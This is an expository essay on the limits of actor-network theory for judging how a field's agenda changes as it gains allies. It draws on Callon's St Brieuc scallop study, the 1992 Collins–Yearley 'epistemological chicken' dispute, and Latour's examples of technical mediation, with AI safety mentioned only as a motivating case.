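# Limits of actor-network theory for judging the costs of translation

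## Actor-network theory and what translation can cost a field

Actor-network theory (ANT) is an approach to studying science and technology that Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law began in the late 1970s and early 1980s. People who use it trace which people, instruments, animals, documents and institutions a scientific project needs, and how its promoters get these to work together. They focus largely on translation, in which a group restates its own aims and other parties' interests so that everyone can pursue them together. In the process, what the group and its allies want changes slightly.

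Suppose a field grows by translation, restating its aims in terms that funders, companies or ministries accept. After ten years it has more money, staff and influence, but its agenda has changed. Did the new alliances corrupt that agenda or improve it? People now ask this about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some think that working with AI companies and governments has distorted its purpose, and others think it has made the field more useful.

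This report uses "the cost of translation" to mean whatever a field gives up or changes in its original agenda to gain allies. Actor-network theory (ANT) has no such term. Its critics argue that it cannot accommodate one, because its users describe people and things in the same terms and take no side on what is true. According to these critics, ANT's users can trace how an agenda changed but cannot say whether the change did any harm.

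### Origins and vocabulary

Callon, Latour and Law started out in the sociology of science, when some sociologists had begun to watch scientists at work. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), an early product of this approach, Latour and Steve Woolgar examined how researchers at the Salk Institute in California established facts. The first edition was subtitled "The Social Construction of Scientific Facts". Lezaun (2017) recounts in *Actor-Network Theory* that the two dropped "social" from the second edition in 1986, arguing that the word had come to apply to everything and so meant nothing. Callon and Latour did not want to use society to explain science. They thought society needed explaining too, and that machines, facts and organisms were a large part of the explanation.

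Actor-network theorists use the word actant, taken from the semiotician A. J. Greimas, for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens in a network. *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network* (Law, 1992) gives the example of an overhead projector in a lecture. The projector amplifies what the lecturer says and leaves the students little chance to answer back, so it helps shape the relation between them. That makes it an actant, which doesn't imply that it wants anything.

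The term "translation" came from the French philosopher Michel Serres, who used it for communication that distorts a signal while passing it on. Callon kept the idea of distortion when he adopted the term. Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, complained that the World Wide Web had led readers to take "network" to mean transport without deformation, when he and his colleagues had meant a series of transformations.

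Enrolment and closure are stages that a translation may reach. Enrolment is getting another party to accept the role that the translation gives it. Closure is the point at which a scientific controversy ends. In Callon's version, this happens when people no longer question the spokesmen, who claim to speak for others, such as voters, patients or shellfish. People can stop arguing over a false claim, so closure doesn't show that a claim is true.

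### Two principles called symmetry

Two different rules in this literature go by the name of symmetry, and each of them gives rise to its own objection.

The older one belongs to the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK), a mainly British school that explains scientific beliefs by social causes. David Bloor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, proposed in the 1970s that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. In the nineteenth century, for example, Félix Pouchet held that life can arise spontaneously and Louis Pasteur denied it. A historian who attributes Pouchet's belief to his politics or career, and Pasteur's to the evidence alone, breaks Bloor's rule, which requires asking about politics, career and evidence on both sides.

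Many readers took this to mean that Pouchet's view was as good as Pasteur's. Bloor told François Briatte in *Interview with David Bloor* (2007) that they had misread him. The rule, he said, is to be equally curious about true and false beliefs, which presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false.

The second rule is generalised symmetry, which Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, presents as a considerable extension of Bloor's symmetry principle. Controversies in science mix claims about nature with claims about society, so the analyst must describe both in the same vocabulary. In his case study, Callon uses the word "dissidents" both for larvae that fail to attach to a net and for fishermen who break an agreement.

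Bloor's rule covers beliefs and therefore the people who hold them, while Callon's covers everything in the story. A sociologist could accept either rule and reject the other. Someone who accepted only Bloor's could explain true and false beliefs in the same way while using separate vocabularies for people and shellfish. Accepting only Callon's would mean describing people and shellfish in the same terms, but the sociologist could still say that somebody's belief about shellfish was wrong. Callon gives up that option by adding a rule of agnosticism, under which the observer judges neither the actors' claims about nature nor their claims about society. He takes care never to present the beliefs of the scientists he studies as an illusion or an error.

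The extension was not welcome in Edinburgh. When Briatte asked Bloor how Latour's additional symmetries had affected the original programme, Bloor answered "adversely". In *For Bloor and Beyond*, Latour (1998) acknowledged the debt to Bloor but argued that nobody could keep the original programme intact, because its definition of the social world was impossible. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, two other sociologists of science, had already attacked the extension in 1992. A moral objection to the extension is easier to answer. Law writes that treating people and objects as not fundamentally different is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position", and that adopting it doesn't require anyone to deny people their rights.

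### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon set out these ideas in a study of a scallop fishery on the coast of Brittany. By the early 1970s, hard winters, starfish and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the stock at Brest. The stock in St Brieuc Bay was also falling, but more slowly. Scallops there lose their coral (the roe) in spring and summer, and buyers preferred scallops with coral, so the boats stayed in port for half the year.

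In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest to discuss whether anyone could farm scallops. Three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for ocean research, had come back from Japan with a technique. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, where scallop larvae anchored themselves and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then sowed the young shellfish on the sea floor and harvested them two or three years later. The French species, *Pecten maximus*, was different from the Japanese one, and nobody knew whether its larvae anchored at all.

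The researchers built their proposal on that gap. Their reports described three other parties and what each stood to gain. In this account, the fishermen were taking every last scallop and would ruin themselves, but they understood their long-term interest and so would want the bay restocked. Scientific colleagues knew nothing about these scallops and would want to learn. The scallops needed shelter to survive. Each party could get what it wanted only through an answer to the question of how *Pecten maximus* anchors, which the three researchers were studying. Callon calls such a question an obligatory passage point. He calls this first step, defining a problem and the parties involved in it, problematisation.

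The next step, which he calls interessement, was to place something between a prospective ally and whatever else might claim it. The researchers did this physically for the larvae by hanging lines of fine-netted bags in the bay, which kept out starfish and held the larvae clear of the currents and the dredge. For the fishermen's delegates, they held a series of meetings, where they presented graphs of the falling stock and accounts of the Japanese results. For colleagues, they gave conference papers showing how little anyone knew.

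Enrolment took longest with the larvae. The first four of these findings come from the trials themselves:

- Of six lines, four worked properly until other disturbances intervened.
- Larvae anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents are weakest.
- They anchored in greater numbers within five metres of the sea floor.
- Collectors of straw, broom or vegetable horsehair slowed their growth, because water could not circulate through such dense material.
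- The totals never reached Japanese levels, so somebody had to decide how many anchored larvae were enough to show that the species anchors.

Colleagues accepted the number as sufficient, provided the three researchers acknowledged earlier work on the subject. The fishermen's delegates agreed to everything without discussion.

In November 1974 the researchers presented their results at the Oceanographic Centre in Brest. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a handful of delegates represented the fishermen. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting ballots, since in both cases a few take part and somebody then speaks for the rest. At this stage, which he calls mobilisation, the translation had worked. The researchers could say that *Pecten maximus* anchors and that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay, and nobody contradicted them.

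Then the researchers repeated the experiment, and the collectors stayed empty. They blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease, but the larvae did not anchor in the following years either. Meanwhile, the scallops from the only successful season were growing on the sea floor inside a protective concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, when scallops fetch their best prices, a crowd of fishermen took them. The researchers' colleagues, laboratory director and funders became sceptical.

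| Party | Aim, as the researchers first described it | What the plan needed from it | Where it stood afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larvae | Survival, by whatever mechanism | Anchor to the collectors | No longer anchoring |
| Fishermen | Quick profits, with some sense of their long-term interest | Leave the young stock alone and wait | Had taken the stock for immediate gain |
| Colleagues | More knowledge of scallops | Accept a small number of anchorages as proof | Doubted the result |
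| The three researchers | Knowledge of a neglected species, a larger stock, an easier life for the fishermen | Show that anchoring works, and credit earlier work | Altering the collectors, and campaigning to educate the fishermen |

The last row bears on the cost of translation. The researchers began as self-described "basic" scientists with a question about larvae. To keep pursuing it, they also had to deal with the fishermen's opinions and even their choice of representatives. Callon does not say whether this was a distraction from marine biology or the part of the job they had wrongly left out.

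His method also makes the second column of the table less reliable than it looks, because the aims listed there are the ones the researchers attributed to everybody in their own reports. Callon thinks that goals form and adjust only through action, and that it would be "absurd" to describe the parties as having worked out theirs independently. If he is right, nobody can simply look up what the fishermen wanted before the researchers arrived and measure the change from there.

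It also matters where the story ends. Lezaun summarises it as one in which the scientists eventually succeed in becoming spokespersons, but in the episode Callon analyses, they end up denounced. Yet Callon also reports that ten years after the Brest meeting there was certified knowledge about the scallops, a community of specialists to study them, and an organised group of fishermen with privileges to defend. By 1984 those fishermen were earning about £25,000 a year, after expenses, for five hours' work a week over six months.

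### Translation as betrayal

Near the end of the scallop study, Callon quotes the Italian pun *traduttore, traditore* ("translator, traitor"). Law (2006) took the pun as the theme of *Traduction / Trahison*, an essay he first prepared for a workshop in 1995, where he writes that "all representation also betrays its object". He means this to include the cases that go well.

His first example comes from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich. A Swedish machine pressed forest waste into briquettes, which Swedish industry burned as fuel. Nicaragua was short of fuel, so the Swedes and the Nicaraguan government tried to move the machine there. They could not use wood, because the forests were remote and Contra rebels held them. Rice waste would not form briquettes, but cotton stalks did. There were too few labourers to gather the stalks, so the project imported a machine from Sudan that uprooted the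 plants, and then built another that also baled them. Cotton waste came in for only ninety days a year, so the project needed warehouses, unlike a Swedish sawmill with its steady supply. After two good years, the stored stalks began crumbling to powder because a beetle that normally lives in bamboo had infested them. The new baler packed the stalks more loosely than the old method, which gave the beetles air. Nicaraguan industry did not want the briquettes because its boilers could not burn them, but households and bakers did, and they kept buying as the price rose.

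By then the raw material, the harvesting, the storage and the customers had all changed. Law concludes that the machine in Nicaragua both is and is not the machine from Sweden, and that the same is normally true of anything that travels. He applies this conclusion to ANT, which had changed as it moved from Paris to Lancaster, Maastricht and San Diego. He recommends ANT partly because these changes are a betrayal of the original theory.

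If every translation is a betrayal, a field can't win allies and keep its agenda exactly as it was. But calling a particular translation a betrayal then doesn't tell us whether it was a bad one. In his retelling, Law calls the briquette project a success because people bought the briquettes. That is a good standard, but it comes from Nicaragua's need for fuel, not from the idea of translation. Someone who cared only about the original plan, to turn forest waste into industrial fuel, could describe the same events as a complete failure.

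### What changed, why, and whether for the worse

Arguments about a change in a field's agenda usually fail to separate what changed, why it changed, and whether the change was for the worse.

ANT is good for finding out what changed. Its users follow a project through its reports, devices and meetings, and they notice changes that a history written around the final result would leave out, such as the concession to colleagues about earlier work or the beetle in the cotton. Scholars disagree more about why an agenda changed. An SSK author would look for social causes, while Callon would point to the whole set of alliances, including those with the larvae. Even if they agreed on why the fishermen broke into the reserve, they could still disagree about whether the restocking plan was good or an imposition on people who had never agreed to it.

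The dispute over ANT's limits concerns the third question, whether a change was for the worse. The political theorist Langdon Winner complained in 1991 that social constructivists, who study how social processes shape technology, don't evaluate it and seem to disdain doing so. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, thinks most of Winner's criticisms also apply to ANT. He adds that this particular criticism shows the approach to be narrow in scope rather than faulty in method, since researchers can explain technical change without evaluating it. *What has become of critique* contains a harsher version of the complaint, that ANT gave up critique too hastily for a value-neutral sociology at a time of growing inequality.

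Answering the third question requires a baseline, a standard or earlier state against which to judge whether the changed agenda is better or worse. The word "corruption" already implies one. Philp (1998), in *Corruption*, describes political corruption as the "decay or perversion" of political rule, in which some group subverts a society's publicly endorsed practices to gain an illegitimate advantage. To apply that description, someone must first say which practices the public had endorsed and which advantages are legitimate. Philp notes that the exact specification is inherently controversial, with classical writers concerned about the collapse of civic virtue and modern ones focused more narrowly on the misuse of public office for private gain. A city whose officials take no bribes but whose citizens have stopped caring about the common good would be corrupt by the classical standard but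 not by the modern one.

People can disagree about the scallop study in the same way. The Christmas Eve raid was plainly a loss if we judge it by the size of the stock, and a gain if we judge it by the fishermen's income that winter. If we judge it by their income in 1984, it hardly seems to have mattered. Someone who values basic research for its own sake would see the researchers' turn to campaigning as a decline, while someone who wanted scallops in the bay would see it as an improvement. Using the original agenda as the only baseline does not help, because every departure from it would then count as a loss and no field could ever improve its aims by changing them.

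## The 1992 dispute called "epistemological chicken"

Any baseline for the scallop project depends on facts about scallops. Whether the Christmas Eve raid wrecked a promising scheme, for instance, depends partly on whether larvae would ever have anchored in the bay in large numbers. In 1992 Harry Collins and Steven Yearley asked where an actor-network theorist gets such facts. Their argument with Callon, Latour and Steve Woolgar takes up about ninety pages of *Science as Practice and Culture*, edited by Andrew Pickering.

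In "Epistemological Chicken" (1992), Collins and Yearley attacked both actor-network theory and the "reflexive" sociology that Woolgar practised. Woolgar answered in "Some Remarks about Positionism". Callon and Latour replied separately, and Collins and Yearley then wrote the final reply.

Collins, Woolgar and Latour had once been allies. *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), an interview about the history of science and technology studies (STS), describes a 1976 meeting at Cornell where they were part of a small group that felt it was against the rest of the world. By the mid-1980s the group was quarrelling over method. As Collins remembers it, Yearley, then one of his critics, complained with two co-authors in 1983 that Collins chose interview quotations to suit himself.

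### The game

In the children's game of chicken, players run across a road in front of oncoming cars. The last to cross wins, and anyone who crosses earlier is a chicken. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science had been playing this game with ordinary beliefs. Each new school gave up one more belief and treated the previous school as timid for having kept it.

SSK authors first gave up the belief that nature settles what scientists conclude. Reflexive sociologists then pointed out that sociology is knowledge too, so if social causes explain what physicists believe, they also explain what sociologists believe. In *The Politics of Explanation*, Latour reports the common charge that relativist sociologists are "sawing the branch upon which they sit". Some reflexive authors responded by writing plays and dialogues that drew attention to how they were constructed. Callon and Latour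 gave up a different belief, that society is something solid that sociologists can use to explain science.

Collins and Yearley saw no natural end to this, and thought that the boldest player would finish with nothing to say. They suggested that too much self-examination leads to paralysis, and compared this to the fate of logical positivism, the philosophical movement that tried to limit meaningful claims to those that people could check by experience or logic.

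Woolgar objected to the whole picture as "positionism", his term for the habit of treating intellectual work as choosing a fixed position and defending it. He thought sociologists question an assumption to find out what happens without it, and that settling on one position would end the inquiry too soon. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bravado. But Woolgar wasn't using scallops to explain anything, so the argument about expertise hardly applied to him.

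### Alternation

Collins and Yearley's own policy was alternation, a term Collins took from the sociologist Peter Berger, whose *Invitation to Sociology* (1963) describes how people can move back and forth between contradictory world views. Under this policy, physicists should remain realists about nature, because they could hardly do physics otherwise. Sociologists should be realists about nature in daily life, relativists about it when they study science, and realists about society throughout. A sociologist who flies to America to interview physicists trusts aerodynamics on the plane, but during the interviews treats what the physicists say about nature as something to explain.

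Collins told Fetz that until 1981 he thought he was proving that scientific knowledge really was socially constructed. Then he realised that he couldn't prove it. He now thought that nature might well determine how disputes turn out, but that this was hard to see in the details of any dispute. From then on he called himself a methodological relativist, meaning that he left nature out because he thought that was the right way to do the sociology of science.

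In *Nature and history*, Bouterse (2016) quotes Collins's justification that scientists generally investigate one cause at a time and hold everything else constant. The sociologist holds the science constant and looks at the social causes. Collins divided the work into stages. The sociologist first shows that experimental results allow more than one interpretation, then looks beyond what normally counts as scientific for whatever stopped people from pursuing the alternatives. Finally, the sociologist connects this with the wider society.

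The comparison with experiment gives Collins less support than he needs. A botanist who keeps the temperature constant while varying the light learns what light does at that temperature, but she can't conclude that temperature has no effect. Collins holds the science constant and then treats it as if it contributed nothing. His method can therefore show that social causes mattered in a dispute, but it can't rule out that nature mattered too.

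### Gravity waves

The study for which Collins is best known grew out of an earlier one on lasers. He told Fetz that in the early 1970s he visited laboratories that were trying to build a new type, the TEA laser. Everyone who had a working laser had spent time with someone else who had one. People without that contact had devices that looked like lasers but didn't work. Collins could easily tell which ones worked, because a working laser made its target smoke or burst into flames.

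For comparison, he also studied the search for gravitational waves, which he and the physicists often called gravity waves. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that moving bodies produce them, but they are extremely weak. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber built a detector, and in 1969 he reported that it had picked some up. According to Iseda's *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, other physicists tried and failed to repeat the result, and by 1975 they agreed that something had been wrong with Weber's experiment.

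Collins was driving across Nevada after his interviews when he realised that in this case he had nothing like the smoking target. Some physicists thought a working detector of that kind would register what Weber's had, while others thought it would register nothing. For about twenty minutes he believed he had ruined his doctorate. Then it occurred to him that if he couldn't tell which detectors worked, the physicists couldn't either, and that this was more interesting than what he had set out to study.

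Collins called the difficulty the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth. But to tell whether a detector is good, they need to know whether it gives the correct result, which depends on whether such waves are arriving. Repeating the experiment doesn't break the circle, yet the physicists did stop arguing. When Collins asked them why they believed some results and not others, their reasons included the experimenter's honesty, personality and nationality, the laboratory's reputation, and whether the person worked in industry or at a university. Many also said that Weber's detector had failed a calibration test. Collins didn't think this settled the matter, since a detector that responds to other kinds of wave may not respond to gravitational ones.

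Allan Franklin, a critic whose argument Iseda summarises, thought the physicists had good scientific reasons to reject Weber's result. Weber said other groups had failed to reproduce it because most of them used a linear algorithm, while his was non-linear. But a few groups tried a non-linear algorithm and still couldn't reproduce his result. Weber also admitted an error in his data analysis. Collins replied in 1994 that he had never called the physicists unreasonable, and that "'reasonableness' is a social category".

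This reply weakens the contrast between social and scientific causes that Collins's method relied on. If good reasons count as social, a sociologist who leaves nature out can still include the failed replications as something physicists found persuasive. Iseda concludes that Collins isn't a relativist in the traditional sense.

### The dilemma about expertise

Collins and Yearley chose two examples of actor-network theory. One was Callon's study of the scallops. The other was Latour's essay on the hydraulic door closer, a device that takes over a porter's job and makes demands of its own on the people who use the door. A stiff one, for example, is hard on small children. Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, their reply, describe the charge against both studies as one of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. Naturalism here means explaining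 scientific beliefs by the way nature is. Technical determinism means explaining what people do by what their machines make them do. SSK authors had spent some twenty years trying to get away from both. (The "Bath school" was Collins's group at the University of Bath.)

The case against the scallop study can be set out in steps:

1. Callon gives the behaviour of the larvae, which anchored in one season and not in later ones, as part of the reason why the project went as it did.
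2. Anyone who gives the larvae's behaviour as a cause has to know how they behaved.
3. People find out how larvae behave by doing research on larvae.
4. So Callon either did this research himself or took the results from people who had.
5. He is a sociologist and hadn't done it, so he took the results from the scientists he was studying.

If Callon claimed to know about larvae himself, readers would want to see his credentials as a marine biologist and would have no reason to prefer his opinion to the three researchers'. If he relied on the researchers, he gave them back the authority that SSK authors had learned to do without. Collins and Yearley concluded that, either way, the radical vocabulary concealed an old-fashioned story in which scientists report what nature did and the sociologist writes it down.

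The third step is too strong as it stands, because a fisherman hauling in the line could have told Callon that a net bag was empty without knowing any marine biology. The argument does hold for the parts of Callon's account that take training to see. In the good season, there were so few larvae that specialists had to agree on whether the number showed anchorage at all. When the bags came up empty, a bystander couldn't tell which of the possible causes was responsible.

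Latour's door closer is less vulnerable to this complaint, since anyone can watch a door shut. The complaint against Latour was more that a mechanic could have told him the same things in plainer words.

### Callon and Latour's answers

Latour and Callon first objected that their critics, Collins and Yearley, placed every account of science on a single line, with explanations of scientific beliefs by nature at one end and by society at the other. On this line, anyone who relies less on society to explain science must rely more on nature, so Callon seems to be moving back towards the scientists' position. He and Latour wanted to explain how people come to divide the world into nature and society, and they denied using either one, or a mixture of the two, to explain science.

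That corrects a misdescription of ANT, but the dilemma doesn't depend on the line, because a reader who has never heard of it can still ask Callon how he knows what the larvae did.

Callon and Latour then drew a second axis at right angles to the first, running from unstable to stable. At the start of the scallop project, the larvae's anchoring and the fishermen's wishes were both at the unstable end. By November 1974 the same negotiations had moved both to the stable end, the anchoring as a fact about nature and the wishes as a fact about society. Both became doubtful again after the empty collectors and the raid. Callon and Latour wanted to start at the unstable end and treat nature and society as results produced together. They thought Collins and Yearley looked only at the stable end and then argued about whether nature should explain society or society should explain nature.

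This helps with the charge of deference. While a question is open, the sociologist has no established fact to borrow, and Callon can follow the negotiations without accepting anyone's claims about larvae. He runs into difficulty when he gives the larvae an active role. He writes in his own voice that the collectors stayed empty, and he treats this as an event that undid the researchers' claim. To say that the larvae undid it, and not just that people changed their minds, he has to know something about larvae at a time when, according to his own diagram, nobody had settled the question. The new axis makes the dilemma harder for him at that point.

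Callon and Latour also argued that Collins broke his own rule by relying on nature in his gravity-wave study without saying so. In that study, he took it as given that other detectors had failed to reproduce Weber's readings. The laser study is an even clearer case. To sort the laser builders into those who had picked up the skill and those who hadn't, Collins needed to know which lasers burned their targets, so his conclusion about how skill travels depends on a fact about lasers.

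Collins could answer that nobody disputed these things and that he was reporting an agreement among scientists. Callon could say the same about the empty collectors. So the objection shows that both sides use undisputed facts about things in their explanations, which counts against a strict policy of alternation. But it doesn't show where Callon gets the disputed facts, and his problem remains even if Collins shares it.

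Callon and Latour's best answer was that scientists disagree, and an outsider can record their disagreements without being able to resolve them and without submitting to either side. Collins and Yearley had written as if relying on scientists meant accepting a single official version of nature. But Callon didn't have to be a better marine biologist than the three researchers to report that they blamed the currents, or that their colleagues had become sceptical.

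This is true, and it defeats the claim that a sociologist who depends on scientists for information must also endorse their conclusions. But the outsider has recorded only facts about people: one group says the larvae anchor and another doubts it. If Callon stops there, the larvae appear in his account only as something people talk about, and he is doing much the same as Collins. If he goes further and says that the larvae refused to anchor, he again faces the question about his sources. His rule of agnosticism favours reporting only what people say, but calling larvae "dissidents" leads him to say what larvae do.

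### "Scientists saying scallops"

In their rejoinder, *Journey into space*, Collins and Yearley (1992) openly took the restrictive option. When a scientist says "scallops", they wrote, "we see only scientists saying scallops", never the scallops themselves or scallops controlling what scientists say. They also wrote that access to nature means access through the sciences, and that no social scientist outside scientific Marxism would expect sociology to provide it. Under this division of labour, scientists keep their authority over nature and sociologists get authority over scientists.

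Collins still held this view in 2012. In *Performances and arguments*, a review of Latour, he remarked that some actor-network theorists had belatedly recognised the problem, but that when they did so they were no longer doing actor-network theory.

Bouterse, a philosopher of history, has two objections to this division of labour. He calls methodological relativism the strongest argument for leaving nature out that doesn't assume society constructs reality, but he doesn't think it succeeds. He imagines a social historian who writes that wheat prices rose, people complained about them and then overthrew the local government. She hasn't studied wheat prices herself, so she cites an economic historian who has. Nobody would tell her to mention only the complaints because prices are outside her field. Callon could presumably rely on other researchers' findings about scallops in the same way.

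His other objection comes from a quarrel in anthropology. Around 1960 Ernest Gellner and Rodney Needham argued over whether an anthropologist could study kinship without regard to biology. Needham said that biology and descent were separate matters. Gellner asked what, other than at least some overlap with physical kinship, could lead anyone to classify a relationship as kinship. Bouterse applies Gellner's point to science. We recognise that Ptolemy and Copernicus were writing about the same thing partly because we have our own beliefs about the solar system. Similarly, a sociologist who hears researchers and fishermen "saying scallops" needs to know something about scallops to see that they mean the same animal.

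Collins's answer to the wheat example is that a sociologist of science is trying to explain how scientists came to believe what they do, while the historian of the revolution isn't trying to explain how economists came to believe in the price rise. If the sociologist uses the scientists' conclusion in the explanation, he ends up saying that people accepted it because it was true, when his only evidence that it was true is that people accepted it.

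Bouterse thinks the circularity is real but affects fewer cases than Collins supposes. A comet can explain why people reported a comet, even when their reports are our main evidence for it. The difficulty arises only when our present belief depends on the outcome of the dispute being studied. A historian of Galileo can safely assume that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, because we have many independent grounds for believing this. A sociologist writing about gravity waves soon after 1975 had little to rely on except the verdict of the physicists he was writing about.

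Callon's scallop case is much closer to the gravity-wave case than to Galileo's. Callon was writing about events only a decade old, and most of what was known about anchorage in *Pecten maximus* came from the three researchers and the colleagues who had assessed their work. Collins and Yearley had picked a case that suited their argument, which is strong against Callon's study but much weaker against actor-network theory in general, since many of its users study matters on which plenty of independent evidence exists.

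Collins and Yearley could extend the argument to every case by saying that all our knowledge of nature comes from the history of science as a whole, so anyone who studies that history must suspend all of that knowledge. Bouterse replies that our knowledge of society also has a history, which is entangled with that of natural science. The same reasoning would require sociologists to suspend their sociology, which Collins and Yearley, as realists about society, don't want to do.

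A practical worry remains after these replies. Bouterse compares sociologists who rely on scientists to political journalists who depend on politicians for their information about the country. Such journalists can still write good articles, but it is harder for them to be critical.

### From explaining science to judging an agenda

The four papers are about how to explain what scientists believe. They don't address whether a field's agenda has become better or worse, and Collins didn't want sociologists of science to take up such questions. He told Fetz that in the early days he and his colleagues "were not interested in making the world a better place". When a president of the Society for Social Studies of Science later called for the field to go into politics, Collins protested.

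But the question about expertise applies to judgements too. Suppose someone says that the St Brieuc researchers improved their agenda when they turned from studying larvae to persuading fishermen. This is partly a view about what matters, such as a steady income for the port, and partly a claim about what works, perhaps that restraint among fishermen would do more for the stock than several more years of experiments with collectors. Whoever makes that claim either knows about shellfish stocks or relies on somebody who does. A complete record of the meetings, graphs and concessions wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't contain the results of experiments that nobody did.

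Judges are in a worse position than sociologists here. Collins and Yearley could avoid needing expertise about scallops by leaving scallops out of their explanations, but someone judging the restocking plan can't, because whether the plan would restock the bay is a large part of the question. Neither alternation nor recording the experts' disagreements solves this problem, since the judge eventually has to decide which experts to believe.

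The circularity that worried Collins also has a counterpart, because a successful translation often produces the experts one would naturally ask about it. Ten years after the Brest meeting, a community of scallop specialists existed because of the project. They were the best people to ask how larvae respond to currents, but they had a stake in the question of whether the money should have gone into larvae at all rather than, say, into policing the dredgers. Bouterse's test, whether these people would believe the same thing if the episode had gone differently, is useful here. Biologists anywhere could check the claim about currents, but the claim about the best use of the money needs the opinion of somebody whose career didn't grow out of the original choice.

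Expertise doesn't settle the whole judgement. Two marine biologists could agree on all the facts about the larvae in the bay and still disagree about whether a larger stock was worth the restrictions on the fishermen. But a person without any expertise in the subject who calls an agenda improved is only saying that they prefer the new one.

Collins and Yearley's position doesn't supply a verdict either. Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, argues that explaining scientific knowledge requires symmetry. But explaining both sides of a dispute by the same kinds of cause doesn't establish which side is right. Under alternation, a sociologist may think that Weber was wrong or that the restocking plan was foolish, but only as a member of the public, with no support from the sociological study.

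Collins himself later found this unsatisfactory as a general attitude to science. He told Fetz that if no opinion is worth more than any other, tobacco companies can pay for papers meant to show that tobacco is harmless and nobody can criticise those papers as unscientific. He then developed a theory of expertise, which gives reasons for trusting some people's judgement on a subject more than others'.

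## Purposes and betrayal when people and things are described alike

Judging whether someone in St Brieuc Bay sold out or let others down requires knowing what the people involved had been trying to do and what they had promised one another. Critics of ANT think that describing people and things in a single vocabulary, as generalised symmetry requires, leaves no room for such facts.

### The argument from purpose

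Several critics have made parts of the argument. In full, it goes like this:

1. A change corrupts an agenda only if it violates a purpose or commitment that somebody held.
2. To show that it did, one has to be able to identify the purpose separately from the change.
3. Actor-network theorists treat purposes and interests as products of the network, which shift as alliances shift.
4. They also use the same words for people and things, and things have no purposes.
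5. So they have no fixed purpose against which a change could count as a violation.

The opening premise is true of corruption but not of every way an agenda can get worse. If the researchers and fishermen had all happily come to prefer a scheme that emptied the bay, they would have violated nobody's purpose, but the bay would still have been empty. The argument therefore concerns charges like betrayal and selling out, and someone who judges an agenda only by its results can ignore it.

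Callon holds that interests are products of the network. He gives the example of the carmaker Renault when EDF, the French state electricity company, announced that electric vehicles would inevitably spread by the end of the century. He asks what Renault's interests were then, and whom anyone could have consulted to find out what it really wanted. In his account of how projects recruit allies, an ally's identity results partly from its link with whoever recruits it.

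But a purpose can come out of a negotiation and still stay fixed afterwards. For example, people make promises while forming alliances, so promises are products of the network if anything is, yet a promise is meant to bind even when interests shift. If the fishermen had promised in 1974 to leave the young scallops alone, they would have broken that promise at Christmas, even if the researchers had talked them into making it.

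So the argument depends mostly on the shared vocabulary. In *Artifacts as Social Agents*, Brey (2005) describes how much Latour's version of that vocabulary leaves out. It describes a policeman directing traffic and a traffic light as having the same kind of link with a driver. It no longer distinguishes physical processes from human actions, or physical laws from social norms.

The most serious loss here is the distinction between laws and norms. When the larvae stopped anchoring, people began to doubt that *Pecten maximus* anchors, but when a driver runs a red light, people say the driver broke the rule and don't doubt the rule itself. An analyst who uses a single word for both departures from an expected pattern can't say whether the pattern or the conduct was at fault.

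Some writers on ANT more or less concede this. Sayes, quoted in The Society Pages, warns that discussing morality and politics within ANT may mean redefining both, since they "evoke an element of purposeful action".

### Betrayal by larvae and by fishermen

Callon's word "betrayal" is a good test because he applies it to both larvae and fishermen. In his account, the larvae that stayed away betrayed the earlier larvae more than they betrayed the researchers. Those earlier larvae had anchored in the good year, and everyone had taken them to represent the species. Callon compares the larvae that stayed away to union members who respond with silent indignation to a deal their negotiators made. The fishermen who raided the reserve likewise disavowed the delegates who had spoken for them.

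Betrayal here means that a population does something other than what its spokesman said it would do. In this sense the word applies to both groups and carries no blame. Callon says in his notes that he isn't attributing motives to anything. For his purposes, it doesn't matter whether scallops behave as they do because of their genes or a divine plan.

This thin sense is useful because it shows that the few larvae and the few delegates misled the researchers in the same way. A historian who treated one failure as biology and the other as local politics might have missed the similarity.

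In the ordinary sense, though, people betray someone only if they break a commitment they knew about and could have kept. It isn't clear that the fishermen did this. Their delegates had agreed to the plan without discussion, and Callon notes that this didn't mean all the fishermen supported it, only that none interrupted the negotiations. Perhaps the men who came on Christmas Eve had never heard of the agreement, or didn't think the delegates could bind them. If so, they broke no promise, and the complaint should be against the delegates for agreeing too readily, or against the researchers for treating a few people's consent as the whole port's.

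None of these questions makes sense for larvae. If we use only the thin sense of betrayal, we therefore can't blame the fishermen, but we also can't consider their possible defence that they had never agreed to anything, or any complaint they might have about researchers who claimed to speak for them.

The researchers didn't treat the two betrayals alike. They altered the collectors for the larvae but began a campaign to educate the fishermen. Callon's prose isn't quite symmetrical either. He writes that the fishermen took the scallops "shamelessly", a word that applies only to creatures capable of shame, and he never uses it for the larvae.

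### The speed bump

People can also change their reasons for doing something without breaking a promise to anyone. In his 1994 essay *On technical mediation*, Latour describes a university that wants drivers to slow down on campus. It could appeal to their consideration for the students or build a speed bump, which will damage the suspension of any car that crosses it too fast. With the bump, the driver's goal changes from not endangering students to protecting the car. Latour calls this change a translation. He remarks that it replaces an appeal to morality with an appeal to selfishness, and that more people respond to selfishness. He noticed that the moral reason had gone, but he didn't count it as a loss.

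Latour took a similar view of hotel keys. Dorrestijn (2015), in *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves*, recounts his example of a heavy fob that gets guests to leave their keys at the desk. They do so because they don't want to carry the fob around, not because they have acquired a stronger sense of duty. Latour called such devices the "missing mass" of morality. He thought people who complain of moral decline had forgotten to count the objects that now produce some of our good behavior.

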